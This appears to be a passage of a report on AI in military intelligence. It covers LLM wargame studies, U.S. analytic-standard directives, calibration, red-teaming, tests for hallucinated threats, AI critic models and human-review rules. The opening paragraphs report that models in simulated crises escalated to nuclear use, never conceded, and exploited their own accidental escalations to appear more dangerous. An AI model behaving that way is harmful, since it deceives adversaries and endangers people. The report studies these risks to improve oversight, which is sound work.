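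In Payne's study, crises developed over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

One of the models, GPT-5.2, escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. A model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline might therefore give very different advice when there is one. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

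The game also included a simple kind of false trigger, in which the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed the accident only to that model. The action still took effect, and the opposing model had no information showing that it was unintended. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the games. Some models then tried to exploit their own accidents, for example by using the other side's alarm to look more dangerous. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because an accident moved GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

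Contradictory evidence is closer to what an intelligence staff faces. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and scored their decisions from 0 to 1. The score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48 when 40% of the intelligence was contradictory. When information was missing, models tended to rely on whatever number was left, such as a troop count. Some decline is unavoidable, because people also make worse decisions when reports conflict. But conflict between reports was often the best clue to a false alarm, and a good adviser would treat it as a reason to pause.

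These games are weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. Payne's countries were fictional, and the rules rewarded victory. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of models' military planning, left out uncertain information, and its results are meant for comparing models, not predicting real behaviour. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so their results don't show whether experienced officials would have threatened nuclear force less often. Real leaders would also have advisers, allies and a fear of dying. Stronger models have appeared since these tests.

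For false triggers, the most important gap is that Jensen and colleagues did not give the models the option to request more information, which is what people did in most of the false alarms that ended well. Researchers could run the same crisis twice, once with a true report and once with a false one, and let the model request the original intercept before it gives advice. They could count how often the model requests the intercept, how often it still recommends force after receiving it, and whether officers given the same reports do any better.

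## Applying analytic standards to AI-written reports

A commander can ask for the original intercept only if the report identifies it. American intelligence agencies have had common written standards for identifying sources since 2007, and most of those standards apply unchanged to AI-written reports.

### Directives 203 and 206

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine rules of *tradecraft*, the working methods of analysis. A report should:

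1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources
2. express and explain uncertainty
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgements
4. consider alternative explanations
5. address what the findings mean for the reader
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain any change from earlier judgements
8. make accurate judgements
9. use graphics where they help

Several of these rules work against hardening. If a claim becomes stronger between two reports and nobody can point to new evidence or reasoning, the second report breaks rule 7. Analytic content in graphics has to meet the other standards too, so a commander's display that reads "Missile boats sailing tonight" must state the uncertainty, just as the full text must. But under rule 8, analysts should not avoid hard judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a program that answered "insufficient information" to every difficult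 question would break that rule.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite a source each time a judgement, an alternative or a confidence level depends on it. They should cite the most original source they can use. If they substantially change the description of an intelligence source's reliability, they must say so and give a reason. Agencies must also keep a record, usually for at least a year, of sources that might disappear, such as a chat transcript. In 2015 that presumably meant a chat between people, but the rule is equally suited to a chatbot's answer.

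In a crisis, agencies may send a report without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources up to 30 days later. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship would have been over by then. The exception made sense when people had to type every endnote. Software that retrieves documents to write a report can record which ones it uses as it goes, so AI should make the exception less necessary.

The directives may not have covered the ship report. The analyst worked for a military command, and the directives apply to the intelligence community as the law defines it, plus any other offices that senior officials designate. Directive 206 is narrower because it covers only the types of report that agencies have put on a central list.

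### The rules on AI

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), added rules for AI. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. They must keep data traceable from a model's input to its output as far as practicable, and list their models in a central registry. Where relevant, they must also design AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. The Trump administration later amended the directive but kept these requirements.

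Directive 505's duty to notify recipients has large exceptions. Agencies need not notify them if operational or security reasons prevent it. Nearly all of the directive also does not apply to AI that is free to the public, provided that agencies use it lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asked a free chatbot whether enrichment plants use vacuum pumps would therefore have no duty under the directive to tell readers. It can also be hard to decide what counts as substantial influence. A program that wrote none of the report but chose which six of 59 intercepts the analyst read could affect it far more than one that corrected the grammar.

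A separate standard from December 2024 covers citations of public and commercial information, including AI output based on it. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, the standard treats AI tools as sources, and analysts must give enough detail for readers to judge what a tool contributed. A model's results can change with its version or the prompt. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes a sample entry that names a chatbot platform and reproduces the prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing. Federal News Network reported that the standard also calls on agencies to reduce how much "unevaluated" open-source data they share.

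If a report's endnotes list a model as a source alongside the intercept it processed, a hurried reader may count two sources. It would be better to cite the intercept as the source and the model as the tool that translated or interpreted it.

In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list of published rules, *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed no replacement for Directive 203 or 206 and no withdrawal of Directive 505, but the list is incomplete because it omits known amendments to 203. Politicians have mostly pressed for speed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported on a presidential memo in June, and Vance (2026), in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, reported that a House committee had approved an intelligence bill with AI among its priorities. It is still unclear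 how either will affect labelling and traceability.

### Words for probability

Directive 203 gives each term for likelihood a numerical range. British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
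| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges, perhaps because few analysts can tell 35% from 40%. The bigger difference from the American scale is in the middle, where a British analyst would call a 42% chance a "realistic possibility" and an American would call it "unlikely". Both would be following their own scale correctly, but the British phrase sounds much more alarming. A program that rewrites one ally's report in another's style could therefore change how dangerous an event seems without changing the estimate. Keeping the percentage beside the word would prevent this.

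Percentages also help with very unlikely threats. A leader who should act on any report with more than a 2% chance of being true can't tell whether to act on one described as "remote", because the term covers both 1% and 5%.

Neither scale includes "may" or "possibly". When the port officer says his boats "may" go out, a careful summary should quote him. Changing "may" to "likely" makes a new judgement, which needs its own evidence.

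### Why a model's confidence is not analytic confidence

An image detector gives a score to each object it finds, and a chatbot can write "I am 90% confident" in its answer. Analysts use "confidence" to describe the quality and quantity of the evidence, which neither number measures. A chatbot could report 95% confidence in a claim that came from a single forged document.

The number may not be a good estimate of likelihood either. Suppose developers tested a detector on pictures, half showing missile canisters and half showing fuel hoses. Among pictures that scored 90%, nine in ten showed canisters. On the patrol boats' pier, though, only one long object in 50 is a canister. A score of 90% multiplies the odds of a canister by nine, from 1:49 to 9:49, so the probability is about 16%. An analyst who copied the score would write "very likely" when the correct Directive 203 term was "very unlikely".

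A model is *calibrated* if the claims it rates 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, and matched less closely afterwards. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked several models to state their confidence in words or numbers. The models were generally overconfident, and most of their figures fell between 80% and 100%.

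In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem and colleagues (2024) showed ten models statements that a speaker had hedged with words such as "likely", and asked how probable the speaker thought each statement was. Seven of the models interpreted the words much as people do, but the models' answers depended more than people's on whether the statement was true. If an agency asks a model to turn a source's "likely" into a percentage, the result may partly reflect what the model learned about the country in training.

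Human analysts have done well on at least one such test. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts with what happened and found that the analysts were well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident.

All the models in these studies are now obsolete, and current ones may be much better calibrated. The 2026 test of forecasts about the Middle East war doesn't show whether they are, because its scoring rewarded overconfidence. An agency could check its own model by recording the model's forecasts and comparing them with events. If the model is well calibrated, about 140 of every 200 events it gives a 70% chance should happen. But collecting 200 forecasts of surprise attacks would take decades, and good calibration on election results or oil prices may not carry over to surprise attacks.

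### What a checker can test

The directives were written for people, but most of their rules translate into something that a checker can test in an AI-written report.

| Standard | What the report must show | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources (203, 206) | A link from each claim to the original passage, with the source's limits | Open the link and see whether the passage supports the whole claim |
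| Uncertainty (203) | Every hedge in the original, attached to the same claim | List the hedges in the original and look for each one |
| Evidence and judgement (203) | A mark on every inference, with the assumption behind it | Cover the marked sentences and check that a source contains everything left |
| Alternatives (203) | The best innocent explanation, and a sign that would support it | Have someone explain the sources before reading the report, then compare |
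| Changes (203) | The new evidence or reasoning behind any stronger claim | Compare the report with the previous version |
| Notice of AI use (505) | Labels on passages that a machine wrote, translated or summarised | Compare the labels with the log |
| Records (206, 505) | A log of prompts, model versions, retrieved documents, outputs and edits | Trace a few claims from the log to the final text |

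The directives do not specify all of this. For example, Directive 505 requires notice of AI use but not a label on each passage.

The log has to include the model's answers, because running the same prompt again may not reproduce an error. It should also include the model's version and the date it was last tested, because a model can get worse as the world changes.

Links from claims to sources help a checker find invented details, but not omissions. Even if all six reports in NSA's 1964 chronology had been cited perfectly, the other 53 would still have been missing. The log should therefore list the documents that a program retrieved but did not use, so that a checker can read a sample of them. This list will still leave out any documents the program never found.

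Software can do much of this work. It can instantly compare two versions or find every sentence that combines a confidence level with a degree of likelihood, which Directive 203 forbids. A second model can check whether a passage supports a claim, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. A person should therefore still open the links behind the most serious claims.

### One report, checked and rewritten

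Suppose a program writes this about the patrol boats:

> Patrol boats at the northern pier are loading missiles and will sail tonight. Intercepted communications and satellite imagery confirm the preparations. The boats will meet a foreign frigate. We assess with high confidence (92%) that an attack on shipping is likely.

A checker with the recording, the image and the log finds a fault in every sentence.

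| Claim | What the checker finds | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The boats are loading missiles | The officer said "the long ones aboard", which could mean fuel hoses | Give both meanings and an estimate |
| They will sail tonight | He said they "may" | Quote him |
| Satellite imagery confirms this | The image shows a truck but not its load | Describe the image |
| They will meet a frigate | No source mentions one | Delete |
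| An attack is likely, with high confidence (92%) | No source mentions a target, and 92% was the detector's score for "truck" | Delete, then state likelihood and confidence separately |

The last fault would be very hard to find without the log, because the number came from a real program but applied to a different claim.

The checker also looks up earlier uses of "long ones" and consults the exercise calendar. The new version reads:

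> Patrol boats at the northern pier are unlikely (about 25%) to be loading missiles. In one partly inaudible call (source A), a port officer spoke of getting "the long ones aboard before the tide" and said the boats "may go out tonight". Sailors here use "long ones" for both missiles and fuel hoses. In 12 earlier calls whose meaning we later learned, the phrase meant missiles three times (source B). A satellite image (source C) shows a truck on the pier, as on most days, but not its load. We judge that the boats are probably taking on hoses for an exercise that starts tomorrow (source D). Our confidence is low because we have only one call and few earlier examples. A picture of canisters on the pier would raise our estimate that they are loading missiles. AI translated the call and drafted this report; an analyst checked the recording and all citations.

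This version is more than three times as long as the original, and some commanders will not read it all. But its first sentence contains the main judgement, and a display with room for only four words could show "Boats active, missiles unlikely". A commander might reasonably decide that a 25% chance of missiles justifies sending a drone, and the report identifies what the drone should look for.

### What British officials wanted to know

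*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should tell senior officials about AI's part in an assessment. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the work from the Alan Turing Institute. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and other government staff. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using invented results from a plausible AI classifier.

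The officials wanted a high level of assurance about an AI system before basing decisions on it. They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes, and they trusted it more when non-AI sources agreed with it. Their technical knowledge varied greatly.

They understandably trust AI more to describe events than to explain them, but this would not protect them from reports of events that never happened. A false claim such as "Crews are loading missiles" is a description, so they would be more inclined to trust it.

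Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. They wanted official guidance on how to word AI-related caveats and when to disclose that AI was used, a review of analysts' training needs, and basic training for decision-makers. They also wanted reports to stay readable for non-specialists, with technical details available on request. They recommended that officials be able to get a short expert briefing just before a high-stakes decision that relies on AI, and that a formal programme accredit AI systems for intelligence analysis.

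The briefing is probably the most useful of these for preventing a false trigger, since it would raise the question of AI use before an operation rather than leave it to be discovered by chance. Providing details on request is riskier because a reader who doesn't know that a claim is doubtful has no reason to ask. The most important caveat therefore has to be in the main text.

The evidence is limited because the study involved only sixteen officials, who knew that researchers were watching them, and it deliberately left out operational and tactical decisions, such as whether to board a ship. It is unclear from public documents how much of the advice Britain has adopted. In the United States, Directive 505 and NGA's accreditation of its models resemble two of the recommendations, but there is no public sign that the British study prompted either.

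### Ignored labels, lost time and human mistakes

Readers may ignore the labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written policy arguments to read. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but it did not make the arguments less persuasive. Commanders reading about a nuclear cargo may respond differently from members of the public reading about policy, but a general label gives them little help in judging a report. If half the reports on a desk say "AI-assisted", the label is no reason to doubt any particular one. A note such as "The model inferred a nuclear use; no source mentions one" identifies the weak claim. Nobody appears to have tested whether such notes change military decisions.

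Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI output by hand could use up the time that AI saves. They cite a 2019 estimate from the consulting firm Deloitte that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year. Forty-five eight-hour days are 360 hours, or 108 minutes per report for an analyst who writes 200 reports a year. Checking five claims at ten minutes each would take 50 minutes, leaving more than half of the saving. Checking 30 claims would take five hours, far more than AI had saved. This is another reason to reserve full checks for reports that might lead to military action. Good links would also make each check faster.

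Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI may also conflict with the British requirement for comprehensive analysis, because analysts could miss important patterns.

The last objection is that people often fail these standards themselves. The reports of 1964 and 2002 failed them, as did the 19 that the CIA retracted or revised in 2026. Checking reports against the standards can also be unreliable. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, questioned whether the official method for rating reports against Directive 203 was reliable or valid. Marcoci and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, had 15 trained raters use a similar method on 64 reports about hypothetical problems. Individual raters often disagreed, but averages across several raters were reliable, and the researchers advised using at least three.

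Checkers can probably agree more easily on whether line 14 of a manifest mentions nuclear equipment than on whether an argument is "clear and logical", so narrow tests may need fewer checkers. An agency could test this by giving the same checkers a mixture of human and AI drafts, without labels showing which are which. If the AI drafts kept more of the original doubts, the agency would have a good reason to use AI for more of the drafting.

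## Red teams and tests of AI systems

An AI-written report can cite every source correctly and still be wrong if its writers never thought of an innocent explanation or the software misread a recording. An *analytic red team* is a group of people assigned to argue against an assessment or to think as the adversary would. *AI red-teaming* means trying to make an AI system fail, before or during its use. Because the two practices share a name, an agency can truthfully claim to have used red-teaming when it has challenged the reasoning but never tested the software, or the reverse.

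Preventing false triggers takes both red teams and tests of the AI systems. If software has turned the port officer's call into an order to load missiles, an analytic red team that reads only the English text will probably debate why the crews are loading them without questioning whether they are. Engineers who had tested the software on noisy recordings beforehand could have found that it invents words. But their tests would not catch an error in reasoning, such as a report that accurately describes a truck on the pier and wrongly concludes that an attack is coming.

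### Methods for challenging an assessment

In *devil's advocacy*, a manager picks an important judgement, such as "the boats are preparing to attack", and asks someone who did not write it to make the best case for the opposite, using the same evidence. The original analysts answer point by point. The manager then decides whether to change the judgement, lower its confidence level or add the dissent to the report.

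A *key assumptions check* is quicker. Analysts list everything that must be true for their judgement to hold, including what seemed too obvious to mention. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, what could make it false, and whether their judgement would still hold if it were false. For the report on the Chinese ship, the list might have included "an intercept mentions nuclear components", which someone could have checked in minutes. A list made in 1964 might have included "the North Vietnamese wrote this message after the battle", which the time of the intercept contradicted.

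*Analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), devised by the former CIA officer Richards Heuer, is more elaborate, and both American and British guides for analysts recommend it. Analysts list every plausible explanation and every piece of evidence, then rate each piece as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. This is how it might look for the patrol boats, with some invented evidence added:

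| Evidence | Missiles for an attack | Missiles for an exercise | Hoses for an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The long ones aboard" | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A truck on the pier | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Crews still have their leave | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The officer used an open radio channel | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| No missile crane on the pier | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

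Next, the analysts remove evidence that fits every explanation, because it cannot help them choose between them. This removes the phrase and the truck, which had made the report alarming. They then rank the explanations by how little evidence contradicts them. The hoses come first, with no contradictions, and the attack comes last, with three.

The analysts also test how much the ranking depends on individual items. A navy planning a surprise might let its crews go on leave as usual and chat on an open channel. Without those two items, the hoses still rank first, but only because of the missing crane, so the analysts should look for a crane in the next satellite image. Finally, they list future signs that would change their minds.

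ACH has no step for base rates. The ranking would be the same whether these boats attacked every week or had never attacked anyone.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day ACH course before the test, and the others took it afterwards. In the test, the analysts judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and 12 facts about the man, such as his language, along with how common each was in each tribe. By Bayes's rule, the most likely tribe was the one with the 30% share, with a probability of 46%.

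| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested whether other assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Gave a final answer that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The training changed how the analysts worked, mostly as its supporters would want, but did not make them noticeably more accurate. Neither group did much better than random guessing, which would have been right a quarter of the time. The base rate is often the best reason to doubt an alarm, so the most worrying result for false triggers is that so few of the trained analysts used the population shares.

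Only five of the 25 analysts trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) followed its rule of counting only contradictory evidence, so the trial tested ACH as people really use it. Dhami and colleagues admit that their task was much simpler than real intelligence work, but they see no reason why a method that failed on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. That is plausible, except that the researchers gave the analysts all four possible explanations, whereas in a false trigger the problem is usually that nobody thinks of the harmless explanation. ACH might help there by making people list alternatives, but this trial could not show whether it does.

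*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts had written down. ACH did not improve these either. But the average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which an agency could do with a spreadsheet.

A separate British experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario adapted from the American intelligence on Iraq's weapons. It found no statistically significant effect on *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, or on the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. Because the sample was small, the experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it may have missed a small benefit. But six experiments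 taken together show little or no overall benefit, and a few of the results suggest harm.

Some evidence supports simpler exercises. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which people became less dismissive of conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. They also cite a training game that reduced confirmation bias for at least two months after one session. An officer about to send planes after a ship could do the first exercise in a minute by asking how convincing the intercepts would seem if they showed the ship to be harmless.

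### Israel's devil's advocates

Even a good challenge to an intelligence assessment has no effect if commanders ignore it. After the surprise attack of October 1973, a commission of inquiry recommended that Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to dispute its assessments. The unit, called Ipcha Mistabra (roughly "on the contrary" in Aramaic), still exists.

The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing Israel's Channel 12, describes four warnings the unit's head gave before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The officer sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and made the same case at intelligence meetings on 26 and 27 September. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was improving its relations with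 Saudi Arabia and because the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had good reason to stress his foresight. But he had sent the notes widely, so a false claim about them would have been easy to expose. His warnings, as reported, explained why Hamas might attack but not when or how. Junior analysts and border sentries had more specific evidence. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, they raised the alarm several times and were also ignored. The Cipher Brief adds that staff passed on isolated tactical reports instead of combining them into a full assessment, which might have been more persuasive.

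A unit assigned to challenge assessments may lose credibility partly because its job is to disagree. If the ordinary assessment is right 95 times in 100 and the unit argues against it every time, the unit will be wrong 95 times, and sensible commanders will learn to discount it. A unit that challenges only a few assessments, and explains why it chose those, should keep more credibility.

The Israeli devil's advocate unit was trying to prevent a missed attack. A devil's advocate trying to prevent a false trigger has to argue that no attack is coming, which is an unpopular position in a country that was recently attacked by surprise.

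### Team B

In the United States in 1976, a challenge to the official assessment probably made it less accurate. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that the agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. The CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let outside experts examine the same data as the government's analysts. The outsiders, known as Team B, worked in three groups, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives.

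The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978), in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, supported outside review but criticised how the organisers carried it out. It found that they had chosen members for the group on Soviet objectives from only one part of the range of opinion, which made the outcome "predetermined". The agencies then sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Garbled, one-sided details leaked to the press. Senator Gary Hart, who later co-wrote the report on NORAD's false alarms, went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker.

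The committee viewed the technical groups more favorably, which had exchanged views with the government's analysts and made a constructive contribution. But it judged only the process and did not assess whose estimates were right. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used Soviet records that became available decades later to check one of the technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet missiles with several warheads. The usual measure of accuracy is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land.

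| Missiles deployed from the mid-1970s | Radius |
|---|---|
| American estimate before Team B | About 470 metres |
| American estimates after Team B | About 400 metres |
| Soviet data | 650 to 700 metres |

American agencies had already overestimated the Soviet missiles' accuracy, and their estimates moved further from the truth after Team B challenged them. Podvig considers this change small, but it mattered when combined with later errors. American analysts put the accuracy of improved versions of the missiles at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners expected 350 to 400. In the early 1980s, American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. Podvig calculates that it barely reached that ability in 1991.

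The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B, crediting it with exposing real faults in the agencies' work, such as *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that an adversary thinks like oneself. That criticism was legitimate however accurate the missiles were. Team B contributed to an arms build-up over several years, not to a military response to one report, so it was not a false trigger. But a headquarters could overestimate a threat in the same way within an afternoon if it asked only people who already feared the worst to review a doubtful report.

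Including people with differing views probably helps reduce bias. In *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008), bias was substantially lower when people worked alone or in groups with differing views than in groups that agreed from the start. The study had only 27 participants, all students, so this is weak evidence.

### Testing a system for phantom events

Analytic red teams work on one report at a time, but testers need many cases with known answers to measure how often an AI system reports events that never happened. They can use old intercepts whose meaning later became clear, and add false and ambiguous items of their own. They should run these tests on a separate copy of the system, because NORAD's 1979 false alarm was caused by a simulated attack that reached live displays.

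In one useful test, testers remove the true answer from the sources. They might delete the cargo from a ship's manifest and ask the system what the ship is carrying. The system should say that the sources do not show it, and any more specific answer is a hallucination or a guess. Some cases should contain real threats, because otherwise a system that always answered "nothing to report" would get a perfect score.

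Testers should then vary the wording of the question. "What is this ship carrying?" is neutral, while "Which nuclear components is this ship carrying?" assumes there are some on board. If the answer changes from rice to centrifuge parts, the system is returning the analyst's suspicion as a finding. Nobody has disclosed how the analyst in the Chinese ship case phrased the question.

Probasco and colleagues recommend testing military AI under different operational conditions and telling users where it performs poorly. They give the example of models that predicted shopping and traffic well until the 2020 pandemic changed people's habits. A war changes how ships and armies behave at least as much, so testers should replay the intelligence traffic from a real crisis at its original volume, with a deadline and the usual reviewers.

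The number that matters most is how many false claims reach a finished report. These invented results show why testers should follow each claim all the way:

| | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with no military event | 400 | 400 |
| The model reports one anyway | 40 | 60 |
| The claim is still in the draft | 30 | 54 |
| The claim is still in the finished report | 6 | 32 |
| Share of cases that end in a false report | 1.5% | 8% |

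The model makes only 50% more errors in the crisis, but more than five times as many false reports get through, mainly because hurried people remove fewer of them. Testing the model alone would have missed most of that increase.

A system that produces no false reports in a test could still produce many in use. If the true rate of false reports is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 400 cases with no false reports, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.75%. At that rate, if analysts asked the system 10,000 similar questions a week, it would produce about 75 false reports a week.

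### What the Pentagon and IARPA have done

There is little public evidence that anyone has tested an intelligence system this way. The best-documented Pentagon exercise was medical. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that more than 200 participants, including doctors and healthcare analysts, looked for faults in three popular language models used to summarise clinical notes and give medical advice. They recorded more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

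Summarising a patient's notes is a fair stand-in for summarising intercepts, since in both a model can invent an event or leave out a word like "possibly". But the 800 findings don't give an error rate, because people trying to break a system ask unusual questions and may report the same fault many times. The total is also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts they made. Red-teaming of this sort is good for discovering what can go wrong, but a fixed set of typical cases is better for estimating how often errors will occur.

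The Pentagon tests AI products before approving them. According to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, it approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August after months of security testing. Security tests can show whether outsiders could steal data from a system, but that is separate from whether the system invents details such as a cargo. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon go beyond pilots and stress-test AI before deployment, which suggests such testing was not yet routine.

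IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, has two relevant programmes. One, *BENGAL*, pays teams at IBM and four universities to study weaknesses in language models, with Los Alamos National Laboratory as an independent tester. One topic is detecting hallucinations without losing a model's ability to draw plausible inferences. This will be difficult, because a filter that deleted everything the sources did not state would also delete most of the analysis. Another is getting reliable information from deliberately corrupted sources.

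IARPA took proposals for BENGAL until February 2024 but now describes the programme as a two-year effort beginning in 2026, and has posted no results. Language models have changed so much in the meantime that BENGAL's methods will matter more than any error rates from the models its teams first planned to study.

The other programme, IARPA's *REASON*, is building an AI critic for drafts that people write. It is meant to work like a grammar checker, pointing analysts to overlooked evidence and weak steps in their arguments. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives the Curveball case as an example of what the tool should help prevent. IARPA planned for the programme to run nearly four years and has posted no results from this one either.

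### A second AI as critic

An AI critic can compare every sentence of a draft with the sources and quickly produce a devil's advocate's case. It should be particularly good at detecting that no source mentions the foreign frigate, or that "may go out tonight" has become "will sail tonight".

Because models tend to share mistakes, a critic model is much less likely to catch an error that it would have made itself. The critic and the first model may also share a bad input. If the transcript already renders static as the word "load", only a critic with access to the recording could notice the error.

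Suppose a model makes 100 false claims, and a second model, the critic, checks its work. Forty of the false claims are invented details, and the critic catches 80% of them. The other 60 are misreadings that the critic tends to share, so it catches only 10% of them. In total, it catches 32 + 6 = 38 errors and misses 62. If the developers had tested the critic only on invented details, they would have expected it to miss about 20. Tests should therefore include the first model's past mistakes, particularly those that fooled people.

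The critic will also flag some true claims. If it flags 5% of the 9,900 correct claims, analysts will get 495 mistaken warnings along with the 38 valid ones, and they may soon stop reading any of them. *BenHalluEval* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write false answers and summaries in Bengali, then scored seven models on how many of these they missed and how many true statements they wrongly rejected. Intelligence agencies would need a similar test on intercepts in the languages they monitor.

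*Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis*, an opinion piece by Keenan, a retired Pentagon and NATO analyst, recommends using several models and structured debate between them. This could expose weak inferences, although if the models share a blind spot, the debate may only make the mistake look well examined. Giving the critic model different material would probably help more than just relabeling it. It could get the recording and the images without the draft report, list every explanation that fits them, and only then compare its list with the draft. If the list includes "fuel hoses" and the draft doesn't, an analyst has a specific explanation to check.

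AI critics also make it easier to repeat the mistakes of Team B. In 1976 an advisory board needed a year and the consent of the CIA's director to get a more alarming assessment from outside experts. An official can now ask a model for the strongest case that the boats are about to attack and get a fluent argument within a minute, whether or not an attack is coming. Agencies can limit this risk by having the critic also argue for the innocent explanation, using the same evidence and at the same length. They can also keep both instructions with the report so that readers know the model was told what to argue.

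## Rules requiring human review

An agency in a hurry can skip a red team or a software test unless a rule requires it. American rules are fairly clear about human involvement in firing weapons. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, for example, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rules for AI-written intelligence are weaker. As of late 2026, agencies generally have to tell readers that they used AI, but no public rule appears to require a second person to check an AI-written report before commanders act on it.

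### Memorandum 25 and its replacement

The United States briefly barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they gave readers enough warning to recognise it as such. The rule was in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 (White House, 2024), which President Biden signed in October 2024, partly to speed up the government's use of AI.

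That rule had two weaknesses. An analyst who rewrote one paragraph of a chatbot's report could argue that the report was no longer based "solely" on AI. The rule also required only a warning, not a check of the report, so commanders who read the warning could still have sent planes after the Chinese ship.

President Trump revoked the memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders agencies to adopt AI faster. "Associated guidance" presumably includes the framework. The phrase is vague enough to raise doubts about Directive 505's duty to notify readers too, but that directive was still on the published list in July.

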